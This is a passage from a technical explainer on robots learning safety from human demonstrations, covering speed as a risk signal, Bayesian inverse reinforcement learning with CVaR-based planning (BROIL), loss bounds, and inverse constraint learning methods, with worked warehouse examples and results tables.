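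Singh and colleagues extended the method to longer planning and a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The method's advantage was clearest when the player's car was at significant risk. Still, the separation by timing is less helpful for catastrophes than for everyday costs, because a driver who reacts well avoids the collision, and her reaction alone may be consistent with a wide range of collision penalties.

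Demonstrations can also leave an operator's attitude to risk ambiguous. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the reward is known and infer a utility function, which describes how much the expert values each possible total reward. They prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another. Demonstrations from every possible environment would remove this ambiguity, but no operator can supply those. They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small decision problem with money at stake. Ten changed their choices depending on how much they had already earned, which the usual IRL models cannot represent.

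### Using speed in place of a dial

An operator using a joystick has no direct way to indicate how much care they are taking. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest speed as a possible substitute. Oh and Matsubara (2024) use speed in a related way in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, relying on the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of people to slow down when a movement has to be precise.

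A neural network learns from the demonstrations to predict the mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ of the human's speed in each state $s$. As in EnsembleDAgger, disagreement among several networks, here the variance $\sigma_\pi^2(s)$ of their proposed actions, measures how uncertain the policy is. The estimated collision risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s) = \frac{\sigma_\pi^2(s)}{\mu(s) + \sigma(s)}$$

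The robot hands control to the human when the disagreement between its networks, divided by the human's speed, exceeds a threshold. EnsembleDAgger uses only the disagreement, so it can miss the danger in a familiar bottleneck, where the disagreement is small. Dividing by speed gives that small disagreement more weight because the human moved slowly there.

Four people with robotics experience taught a real arm to reach for a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. They had practised until they succeeded reliably.

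| Average result | EnsembleDAgger | With human speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success during training, shaft | 41.1% | 100% |
| Success during training, ring | 39.8% | 100% |
| Success without help afterwards, shaft | 42.5% | 100% |
| Success without help afterwards, ring | 55.0% | 100% |
| Handovers to the human, shaft | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Handovers to the human, ring | 20.3 | 16.0 |

The improvement is large, and the robot learned where collisions were likely without having to collide with anything. It scored perfectly after training, but with only 40 runs per task, its true failure rate on each task could still be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level.

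The method depends on demonstrators slowing down where the task needs precision, but Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that someone who values speed over safety may move fast anyway. The method then underestimates the risk where the robot should ask for help. *Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning* (Oh, 2024) lists such differences between people as an open issue, along with the lack of any guarantee against collisions.

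Oh's method also uses speed to adjust noise injection, adding smaller disturbances where the demonstrator slows down. This makes the task easier to finish safely, but the data then contain fewer recoveries from large errors close to danger, which SAFE-GIL is designed to collect.

### Slow because of danger or because of difficulty

People slow down to thread a ring with 2 mm of clearance because it is difficult, even if a collision would do little harm. Whether an operator slows down because of difficulty or potential harm matters a great deal if the robot uses speed to estimate a penalty. It hardly matters if the robot is only deciding when to ask for help, since being too cautious only leads to an unnecessary question.

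A second simple model, again only an illustration, shows why. An operator drives past a hazard along a passage of length $L$, and every second costs 1 point. Let the chance of a collision be $kv^2$, where $v$ is the speed and $k$ describes how difficult the passage is. The square reflects the fact that braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a collision costs $D$ points, the total expected cost and the speed that minimizes it are

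$$\frac{L}{v} + D k v^2, \qquad v^* = \left(\frac{L}{2kD}\right)^{1/3}$$

Only the product $kD$ affects the best speed. The operator may halve her speed because a collision would be eight times as bad, or because it would be eight times as likely at any given speed. In the cliff experiment, the failure probability at every level of care was known, so the remaining differences could be attributed to severity.

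Experiments with remote-controlled robots confirm that difficulty alone changes speed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people drive a simulated robot along the same route with delays of up to half a second between joystick and robot. They drove more slowly as the delay grew, with the first significant drop in speed between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A robot that equated slowness with danger would mistake a poor network connection for a more hazardous route.

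An operator's care also depends on what the operator knows. In *Cognitive and Behavioural Effects of Haptic Feedback for ROV Teleoperation* (Brown, Farkhatdinov and Jenkin, 2026), eight novices steered an underwater robot through a current they couldn't see. They averaged 0.291 m/s without any cue, and 0.388 m/s when a touchpad under their fingers vibrated to indicate the current. By the formula above, the slower speed would imply that a collision was 2.4 times as severe, although the current and the robot were the same.

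Speed varies between people as well. In the balloon-pumping game analysed in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the more risk-averse half of the players took 30% longer over each pump than the others. In *From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (2021), Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues enabled a humanoid robot to tell from camera images whether a person was moving an object carefully, with up to 81.3% accuracy. But even when a robot recognizes care correctly, there can be several reasons for it. *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (2021) points out that people may handle an object with care because it is fragile, because its contents could spill, or because it has sentimental value.

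For robots controlled by joystick, Oh and Matsubara propose using the time people take to decide instead of the speed of their hands. This could reverse the signal, because people may decide faster when one option is much worse than the other. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which evidence for one of two options builds up at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold. In that model, a choice between equally good options takes 0.25 units of time on average, and a choice between options that differ by 10 points takes 0.05. An operator who sees a child in the aisle brakes at once, but she may hesitate between two harmless ways round a pallet. If she does, a robot that took hesitation as a sign of severity would treat the pallet as a more serious hazard than the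 child.

Fast reactions can reveal hazards. *People as Sensors* (2017) uses the behaviour of other drivers to infer whether a pedestrian is hidden from an autonomous car's own sensors. This helps the car find the hazard, but the car needs another source of information about how severe hitting a pedestrian would be.

Bodily signals are another possible source of evidence about severity. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on people's pulse measurements, which change when the body prepares for danger. Adding this reward reduced the number of collisions during learning in a simulated driving task. An operator's pulse rate might help distinguish a frightening part of a task from a fiddly one, though effort and frustration can raise it too.

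An engineer could also separate danger from difficulty by changing the danger and keeping the difficulty the same. An operator could drive the same robot through the same gap twice, first between stacks of empty boxes and then between stacks of glassware. If she drove half as fast past the glass, the formula would give hitting it eight times the severity of hitting the boxes. This comparison only works for hazards she drives close to. If she always keeps well away from the edge of the loading dock, the engineer has no speed to measure there.

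## Planning for terrain that no demonstration crossed

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a metal grating in the floor. Its operator only drove in aisles without one, so her demonstrations don't show whether the grating is harmless or would wreck the robot. The shortest route crosses it, and a detour over ordinary floor loses 5 points. Many IRL methods pick a single reward function from those that fit the demonstrations, and the robot then plans as if that one were correct. It could instead keep all the candidates and look for a route that is acceptable under nearly all of them.

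### A probability for each reward function

*Bayesian IRL* assigns a probability to every candidate reward function $R$. The designer first chooses a *prior* $P(R)$, the probability of each candidate before any demonstrations. Bayes' rule then combines it with the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\,[\,Q_R(s_i,b) - Q_R(s_i,a_i)\,]\big)}$$

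Here $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and the expert's action at the $i$-th of $m$ recorded steps, and $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total future reward, measured by $R$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The fraction is the probability that the expert chooses $a_i$ from the available actions $b$, under a model in which she is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and with a large $\beta$ she almost always picks the best action. The result, $P(R \mid D)$, is the *posterior*. A computer usually approximates it by sampling a few thousand reward functions, drawing more probable ones more often.

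Suppose that, under the prior, the penalty for crossing the grating is 1 point with probability 98% and 100 points with probability 2%. Demonstrations from aisles without a grating are equally likely in both cases, so the posterior is the same as the prior. Now suppose the operator meets a grating once and takes the 5-point detour. With $\beta = 1$, the modeled probability of this choice is 1.8% if the penalty is 1 point and nearly 100% if it is 100 points, so the probability of the higher penalty rises from 2% to 53%. With $\beta = 0.1$, which allows for many more mistakes, it rises only to 4.8%.

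### Averaging over the worst cases

Without that detour, the robot has only the original probabilities. The average cost of crossing is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 points, which is less than 5, so a planner that uses the mean crosses. A planner that uses CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, looks at the worst 10%. These consist of the 2% in which crossing costs 100 and another 8% in which it costs 1:

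$$\frac{0.02 \times 100 + 0.08 \times 1}{0.10} = 20.8$$

The detour costs 5 points in every case, so the cautious planner takes it.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two criteria in a method called BROIL. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)]$$

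where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the policy's expected total reward if $R$ is the true reward function, and $\alpha = 0.9$ selects the worst 10%. The designer sets $\lambda$ between 0, for full caution, and 1, for the plain average. At the grating, the robot takes the detour unless $\lambda$ is above 0.89.

This CVaR is an average over possible reward functions, whereas the cautious drivers in the previous section worried about possible outcomes. BROIL therefore protects against uncertainty about the reward, but not against rare accidents whose odds are known. If every crossing were known to carry a 2% chance of losing 100 points, the expected loss would be 2.98 under every candidate reward function, the CVaR would also be 2.98, and BROIL would cross.

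### The linear programme

For a robot with a finite list of states and known dynamics, BROIL becomes a linear programme. Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with each later step counting less by a factor $\gamma$. The total reward under a sampled reward function $R_i$ is then the sum of $u(s,a)R_i(s,a)$, written $R_i^\top u$, which is linear in $u$. CVaR can also be written without sorting the cases:

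$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\ \sigma - R_i^\top u)\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of $R_i$. For the grating, the best $\sigma$ is −1, which gives −1 − 10 × 0.02 × 99 = −20.8, as before. Replacing each inner maximum with a variable $z_i$ makes everything linear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\quad & \lambda \sum_i p_i R_i^\top u + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\\
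\text{subject to}\quad & z_i \ge \sigma - R_i^\top u, \quad z_i \ge 0, \quad u \ge 0,\\
& \sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s
\end{aligned}$$

The last line requires the robot to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ describes the dynamics. In each state, the robot then chooses actions in proportion to $u(s,a)$. Once they had the reward samples, Brown and colleagues solved a problem with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

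### One demonstration on a red and white grid

To test BROIL on ambiguous data, Brown and colleagues built a small simulated grid of red and white cells. The only demonstration reached the exit over white cells. This suggested that red was worse than white, but not how much worse. The demonstration also didn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out led through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior with $\beta = 10$ and planned for the worst 5%.

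The planner that used the mean took the shortcut through red. Surprisingly, the fully cautious planner did too, crossing a red cell at the far right. The cautious planner avoided red completely only when Brown and colleagues redefined $\psi$ as the policy's reward minus the demonstrator's.

The reason is how the rewards were scaled. Demonstrations don't determine the overall scale, so each sample was adjusted to make the squares of its two colour weights add up to 1. No sample could then give red a disastrous penalty in absolute terms, and some of the worst totals came from samples that also penalized white heavily, which counted against the long way round. Subtracting the demonstrator's reward changes this because her total also includes penalties for white cells but never for red ones.

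Both versions of BROIL did better than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst conceivable reward, however unlikely. The worst-case method avoided red but sometimes wandered instead of leaving. However, the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had planned with, and the grid had no true reward. The result is evidence that BROIL finds the compromise the designer asked for, but it provides little evidence about whether that compromise is safe.

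### Bounding the possible loss

The same samples can be used to check a policy before deployment. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) calculate how much reward the policy would lose under each sample compared with the best policy for that sample. They sort the losses from smallest to largest and take a high percentile, called the *value at risk* (VaR). To allow for sampling error, they use a loss slightly further up the list. With 2,000 samples, the upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence is the 1,916th smallest loss instead of the 1,900th.

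In 200 random grids, the bound from a single demonstration was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. An older bound, which does not use how likely each reward is, would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be equally tight. In a driving simulator, one demonstration of 100 steps was enough to rank three policies correctly: one that avoided other cars, one that ignored them, and one that tried to hit them. A simpler bound, based on how often each policy was in each lane or in a collision, ranked the safe policy last because that policy kept mostly to the right-hand lane, while the demonstrator changed lanes at random.

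VaR can miss rare catastrophes because it ignores the size of losses beyond the chosen percentile. A policy that crosses the grating loses nothing in 98% of cases and 95 points in the other 2%. Its loss is therefore 95 points at the 99th percentile but zero at the 95th, where the policy would look perfect under the bound. CVaR averages the losses beyond the percentile, so it includes these rare cases, which is one reason Brown and colleagues chose it for BROIL.

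### Asking where the loss could be largest

A robot can also use these losses to decide which demonstration to request next. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a method in which the robot calculates the VaR of its current policy from every possible starting state and asks the expert what to do in the worst one. It updates the posterior with her answer and repeats this until the largest VaR falls below a chosen limit. The robot can ask in advance, in a simulator, about situations that might take years to come up, whereas a robot that asks a mentor while it works has to wait for them. In a simulated driving task, the robot asked about rarer situations as it received more demonstrations.

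In a grid with few informative starting states, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the method did to achieve a low worst-case loss. The method's advantage was small where almost any question was informative. Because the method uses VaR, which ignores losses beyond the chosen percentile, a robot using the 95th percentile would never ask about the grating.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out another weakness. A bad choice late in a run may cause a large loss from the starting state, and asking about the later state would then be more useful. Their method requests the demonstration that should reveal most about where the policy errs, and they prove an upper bound on the average number it needs. For 100 states, four actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 90% chance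 of losing less than 0.1 points, the bound is over a trillion demonstrations. In their experiments on grids with 100 states, a variant that concentrates on frequently visited states reached this standard within 50 demonstrations.

### From grids to images and vehicles

Real robots have continuous states and often unknown dynamics, so the linear programme can't be used. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) instead optimize the BROIL objective by trial and error. They score every trial run under all the sampled rewards, then adjust the policy, giving extra weight to the rewards under which it does worst. Scoring each run under many rewards instead of one takes more computation but no additional runs.

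The posterior itself has been harder to scale, because finding $Q_R$ for each new candidate means solving a planning problem. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate a probability distribution over the Q-values instead. Getting from these to the rewards takes one step:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

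where $s'$ is the next state. From raw images and 20 demonstrations per game, the method averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that doesn't estimate a posterior.

Those games were used to test average scores, not caution. Bajgar and colleagues tested caution on 100 random grids. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, planning for the worst 10% of rewards lowered the true score from 70.8 to 66.9. It raised the average over the worst 10% only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. The policy that was best under the true rewards scored −4.1 on this worst-10% average because it wasn't designed to avoid states that the demonstrations gave little information about.

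*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on a full-size off-road vehicle. A neural network trained on about four hours of expert driving used camera images and laser scans to predict a range of possible penalties for crossing each 40 cm square of ground. The vehicle drove a snowy 1.4 km course with traffic cones, which were absent from the training data. The planner without CVaR tried to drive through the cones, while the one with CVaR went round them through the grass.

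| Planner | Collisions | Interventions by the safety operator | Average speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| With CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |

The paper's text mentions only one collision without CVaR, and either count is too small to measure a collision rate. The system also estimates a separate cost distribution for each square instead of a posterior over whole reward functions. Adding up the squares' worst cases can exaggerate a route's danger. For ten unrelated patches like the grating, the sum is 208 points, but the true average over the worst 10% of cases is about 126.

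### What the caution depends on

None of these methods can protect against a hazard that the candidate rewards can't represent. If the robot's description of the floor doesn't distinguish oil from water, every candidate gives both the same reward. Demonstrations of driving safely through puddles then make oil look safe too, and no setting of $\lambda$ helps. The cones were new to the off-road vehicle, but its sensors and features could distinguish them from an open trail.

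The prior matters most where there are no demonstrations to correct it. Planning for the worst 10% makes a rare hazard count only ten times as much, as it did for the expert beside the cliff. If the designer had put the probability that the grating is hazardous at 0.2% instead of 2%, the average over the worst 10% would be 2.98 points, and the cautious robot would cross. A prior that underestimates a hazard tenfold therefore cancels the extra weight that caution gives it. In the grid tests by Bajgar and colleagues, the prior matched the distribution that had generated the rewards, but a warehouse robot will not have that advantage.

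A robot that overestimates the expert's reliability also becomes too confident. When Brown and Niekum's simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, their bounds were accurate for $\beta$ up to 10, but at 50 they often underestimated the true loss. Even a low $\beta$ does not account for inattention, because the model assigns almost no probability to mistakes that lose many points. If the operator crosses the grating once because she didn't notice it, even with $\beta = 0.1$, the robot's estimate of the probability that crossing loses 100 points falls from 2% to about one in 390,000.

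Too much caution can stop the robot from working. If every route includes some unfamiliar floor, each one rates poorly in the worst cases, and staying put may rate best. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) avoids one cause of this by treating ground that nobody has driven on as unknown instead of impassable. Triest and colleagues make their vehicle more cautious when it is moving fast and less cautious when it is making little progress. This gets an overly cautious vehicle moving again, but it can also reduce caution when the vehicle has slowed down for a real hazard.

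## Inferring forbidden states from safe trajectories

A robot that plans for the worst 10% of reward functions will still drive across the grating if the detour is long enough. For some hazards, a designer wants the robot to stay away however long the detour is. Inverse constraint learning infers such absolute prohibitions from the extra reward that an expert passes up.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this inference in a strict form. If the expert always takes the most efficient safe route, every more efficient route that the robot could physically drive must break some unknown rule. The algorithm samples these more efficient routes at random, divides the floor into cells, and searches for a labelling in which every cell the expert crossed is safe and every sampled route contains at least one unsafe cell.

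Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds to reach the lift, although a 40-second route leads through cells A, B and C of the packing area. This shows only that at least one of the three cells is forbidden. If she drives through A and C on other errands, B must be the forbidden cell.

Real operators rarely find the best route, so Chou and colleagues allow the expert's route to be worse than the optimum by up to a fixed percentage. If that is 10%, a 60-second drive implies that no safe route takes less than 54.5 seconds. The 40-second route is still unsafe, but a 56-second route that she did not take is no longer necessarily unsafe.

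### Choosing the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities instead of strict logic. They assume that an expert usually picks routes with a high reward but sometimes picks worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a permitted route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

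$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{permitted } \xi'} e^{R(\xi')}$$

and a forbidden route has probability zero. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the recorded routes more probable. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose three routes lead to the lift. The route through the packing area earns 2 points more than the main aisle, and the route through the yard earns 3 points less. In ten recordings, the operator always takes the main aisle.

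| Forbidden | Probability of choosing the main aisle | Probability of all ten recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 11.9% | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Packing area | 95.3% | 62% |
| Packing area and yard | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the packing area explains almost everything in the recordings, but forbidding the yard as well makes them even more probable. Without some restriction, the highest-scoring answer always forbids everything the expert didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the size of the forbidden set.

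Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time. They stop when the next constraint would hardly reduce the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the predicted and recorded routes. In the example, forbidding the packing area reduces the divergence by 2.08, and forbidding the yard reduces it by a further 0.05. With their preferred threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would forbid only the packing area.

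The method was tested on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle and marked enough of its squares as forbidden to make a route through it unlikely, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, more demonstrations led to fewer false constraints.

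The method cannot tolerate violations in the data. If one operator cuts through the packing area once, perhaps by mistake, the algorithm can no longer forbid it.

### A game over many tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn the search into a game that works with neural networks and continuous states. They use demonstrations of $K$ tasks that have different rewards $r_k$ but share one unknown constraint. The game alternates between two problems:

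$$\text{inner:}\quad \pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, r_k) \ \text{ subject to } J(\pi, \hat c) \le \delta$$

$$\text{outer:}\quad \hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J(\pi_k, c) - J(\pi_k^E, c)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi, r)$ is the expected total of $r$ when policy $\pi$ controls the robot, $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's policy for task $k$, and $\delta$ is the permitted cost. The inner problem is ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with the current guess $\hat c$ as the safety cost. The outer problem is to find a new cost that is high for the robot's behaviour and low for the expert's. It also includes the robot's policies from earlier rounds, so the guess doesn't oscillate.

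In the first round, the robot has no constraint and drives through the packing area. No operator does this, so the outer problem assigns a cost to the area. The robot then finds another route, which also gets a cost if operators avoid it.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the guessed constraints produces a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but not that the expert is optimal. In a test with random noise in the expert's actions, the method inferred the wrong constraint, but the resulting policy got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

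A wrong constraint causes more problems when the robot gets a new task. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. A network trained on one of ten tasks, each with a different destination, inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Combining ten separately trained networks didn't help, but one network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

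### Why the forbidden zone is larger than the obstacle

Qadri and colleagues prove that, with enough data, these methods find the backward reachable tube, which includes the obstacle and every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it.

The proof begins with two imaginary experts, one who must never hit the obstacle and one who must never enter the tube. Both have the same best policies, because entering the tube always ends in a collision. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which rule an expert was following.

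Qadri and colleagues then analyse the first round of the game, with one task and a perfect learner. The robot has no constraint yet, and its training includes a bonus for random behaviour, so it visits every state with some probability. The constraint is a classifier that tries to separate the robot's states from the expert's. If $\rho_{\text{robot}}(s)$ and $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)$ describe how often each visits state $s$, the best classifier gives that state a score of

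$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{robot}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

Inside the tube, $\rho_{\text{expert}}$ is zero and the score is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert also behaves randomly enough to visit every safe state occasionally, so the score is finite everywhere else and the tube is exactly the set of states with an infinite score.

A human operator is unlikely to satisfy this assumption. If she never drives at 2 m/s within 3 m of a shelf, $\rho_{\text{expert}}$ is zero there too, and the inferred forbidden zone at that speed begins at 3 m instead of 1 m. The theorem therefore describes the best case. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that one task seldom covers the whole safe region, but note that many tasks together cover more of it.

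Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car whose state consists of its position and heading. The car had to get from various starting points to various goals without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. A disturbance could push it at a speed of up to 0.6 along each axis. With two versions of the car, they trained an expert policy for each of about 200 tasks, recorded its runs, and used Kim and colleagues' method to infer constraints from them. They then compared these constraints with tubes they had computed directly from the dynamics.

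The agile car could change its forward speed of 0.6 by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it could reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance could push it. Its tube was only slightly larger than the obstacle. The less agile car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at 0.1, and the disturbance could push it into the obstacle from further away. Its tube and inferred constraint were both visibly larger. For both cars, the inferred constraint resembled the computed tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the safe region that the 200 tasks didn't cover.

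The experiment used only one obstacle and a car with three state variables, but it was right to vary the car and keep the obstacle the same. The inferred constraint changed with the car. Earlier studies often used agile robots, for which the tube and the obstacle almost coincide, which may be why they missed the difference.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

Suppose one warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s² and another, with a heavy load, at 0.5 m/s². At 2 m/s, the first needs 1 m to stop and the second needs 4 m. Even with ideal demonstrations, the method would infer a forbidden zone extending 1 m in front of a shelf for the first robot and 4 m in front of the same shelf for the second.

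The light robot becomes needlessly slow if an engineer gives it the heavy robot's constraint. At a distance of 1 m, the heavy robot can stop only from 1 m/s or less, so the light robot must obey that limit too, although it could stop from 2 m/s.

When the heavy robot uses a constraint learned from the light robot, the result depends on how it applies the constraint. If it plans ahead using its own braking ability, it correctly starts braking at 4 m to stay out of the light robot's zone. If it only checks whether it is about to enter the zone, it brakes at 1 m and hits the shelf at 1.7 m/s.

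Qadri and colleagues analyse only the case in which the robot plans ahead. They argue that a constraint from a moderately agile robot can then make a less agile one too cautious, but their own definitions seem to rule this out. If the less agile robot stays out of its own tube (the states from which it can't avoid failure), it also stays out of the moderately agile robot's smaller tube inside it, so the added constraint doesn't restrict it any further.

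A proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations on robots with different dynamics and forbid only the states that all the inferred constraints share. For the two warehouse robots, this gives the 1 m zone, which is closer to the shelf's true position but still not the shelf itself.

They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the constraint can depend only on distance to the shelf, an operator who creeps up to the shelf shows that every distance is permitted. The constraint then covers only the shelf itself, and each robot can work out its own braking distance. This wouldn't work for avoiding people if operators never drive close to them at any speed.

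An inferred constraint can also be the basis for a run-time check, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025).

### Imagining the better-paying paths

The game by Kim and colleagues learns which states are forbidden by letting the robot enter them during training. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to drive through the packing area to discover that operators avoid it. A later method, ICSDICE, learns entirely from recordings, but these must include a second set of inferior runs that may violate the constraint.

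Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the missing runs with a learned model. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, works as follows:

1. A neural network learns from the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Starting from a recorded state, the method adds random noise to the expert's next 24 actions. It does this 64 times and predicts where each version would lead.
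3. It keeps the imagined paths that score higher than the expert's own actions.
4. A second network learns to label the kept paths as forbidden and the expert's states as permitted.

The score of an imagined path with states $x_h$ and actions $u_h$ is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{23} \gamma^h\, r(x_h, u_h) + \gamma^{24}\, \hat V(x_{24})$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the reward still to come. Without $\hat V$, a robot that sped into a dead end could appear to have found a better path.

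If the expert is optimal and the model and $\hat V$ are exact, any path that scores higher than hers must break the constraint. Otherwise, she could have followed it for 24 steps, continued safely from there and earned more than she did.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. They imply that if a small change of action would increase the expert's reward and she doesn't make it, the constraint must be preventing her, so she must be right at its edge. For example, an operator who drives past a packing station at exactly 1 m/s, even though driving faster would increase her reward, is probably at a speed limit. The second network's training therefore also penalizes departures from a simplified version of these conditions.

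The network needed both the imagined paths and the KKT conditions. With only the imagined paths, it rejected every transition in a test set, including the safe ones. It was too permissive in four of five environments when it had only the KKT conditions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ICSDICE and with SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to output a constraint. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which each resulting policy violated the true constraint.

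| Simulated robot | Forbidden | ICSDICE | SMODICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged | Moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
| One-legged | Bending its foot joint too far | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Going too far backwards | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged | Moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

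Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE in every environment, although its constraint network was trained only on the expert's data. SMODICE had even fewer violations on the two-legged robot but earned much less reward there. Between 92% and 100% of the imagined paths that Counterfactual KKT kept did contain a violation, so the central inference was usually correct even with a learned model.

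To match the ICSDICE test procedure, Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on recordings of the inferior runs as well as safe data, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint rejected. The remaining violations are far too frequent for tasks where a violation could cause irreversible harm. At ten decisions per second, a robot that entered a forbidden state in 2.8 of every 1,000 steps would do so about once every 36 seconds.

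The model can also be wrong in the situations that matter most, because it learns only from the expert's recordings. If she never braked hard, its prediction of how the robot responds to hard braking is a guess. Zhang and colleagues list relying on the model outside the demonstrations as a limitation.

### SafeQIL: discouraging the unfamiliar

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover the constraint at all. In their method, SafeQIL, a network estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations. The robot then learns from a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

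$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big) \log \phi(s)$$

If a step earns 1 point, the robot receives 0.89 points when $\phi$ is 90% and −1.97 when $\phi$ is 10%. SafeQIL also discourages the robot from assigning a higher value to an action in an unfamiliar state than to the expert's action in the closest demonstrated state. A robot that has strayed can still improve its prospects by returning to familiar states.

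Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, using a keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with three methods that learn from demonstrations:

- *ICRL*, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), builds on the likelihood method by Scobee and Sastry and trains a network to recognize permitted actions.
- *VICRL*, from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), estimates a probability distribution over constraints.
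- *SAC-GAIL* imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward.

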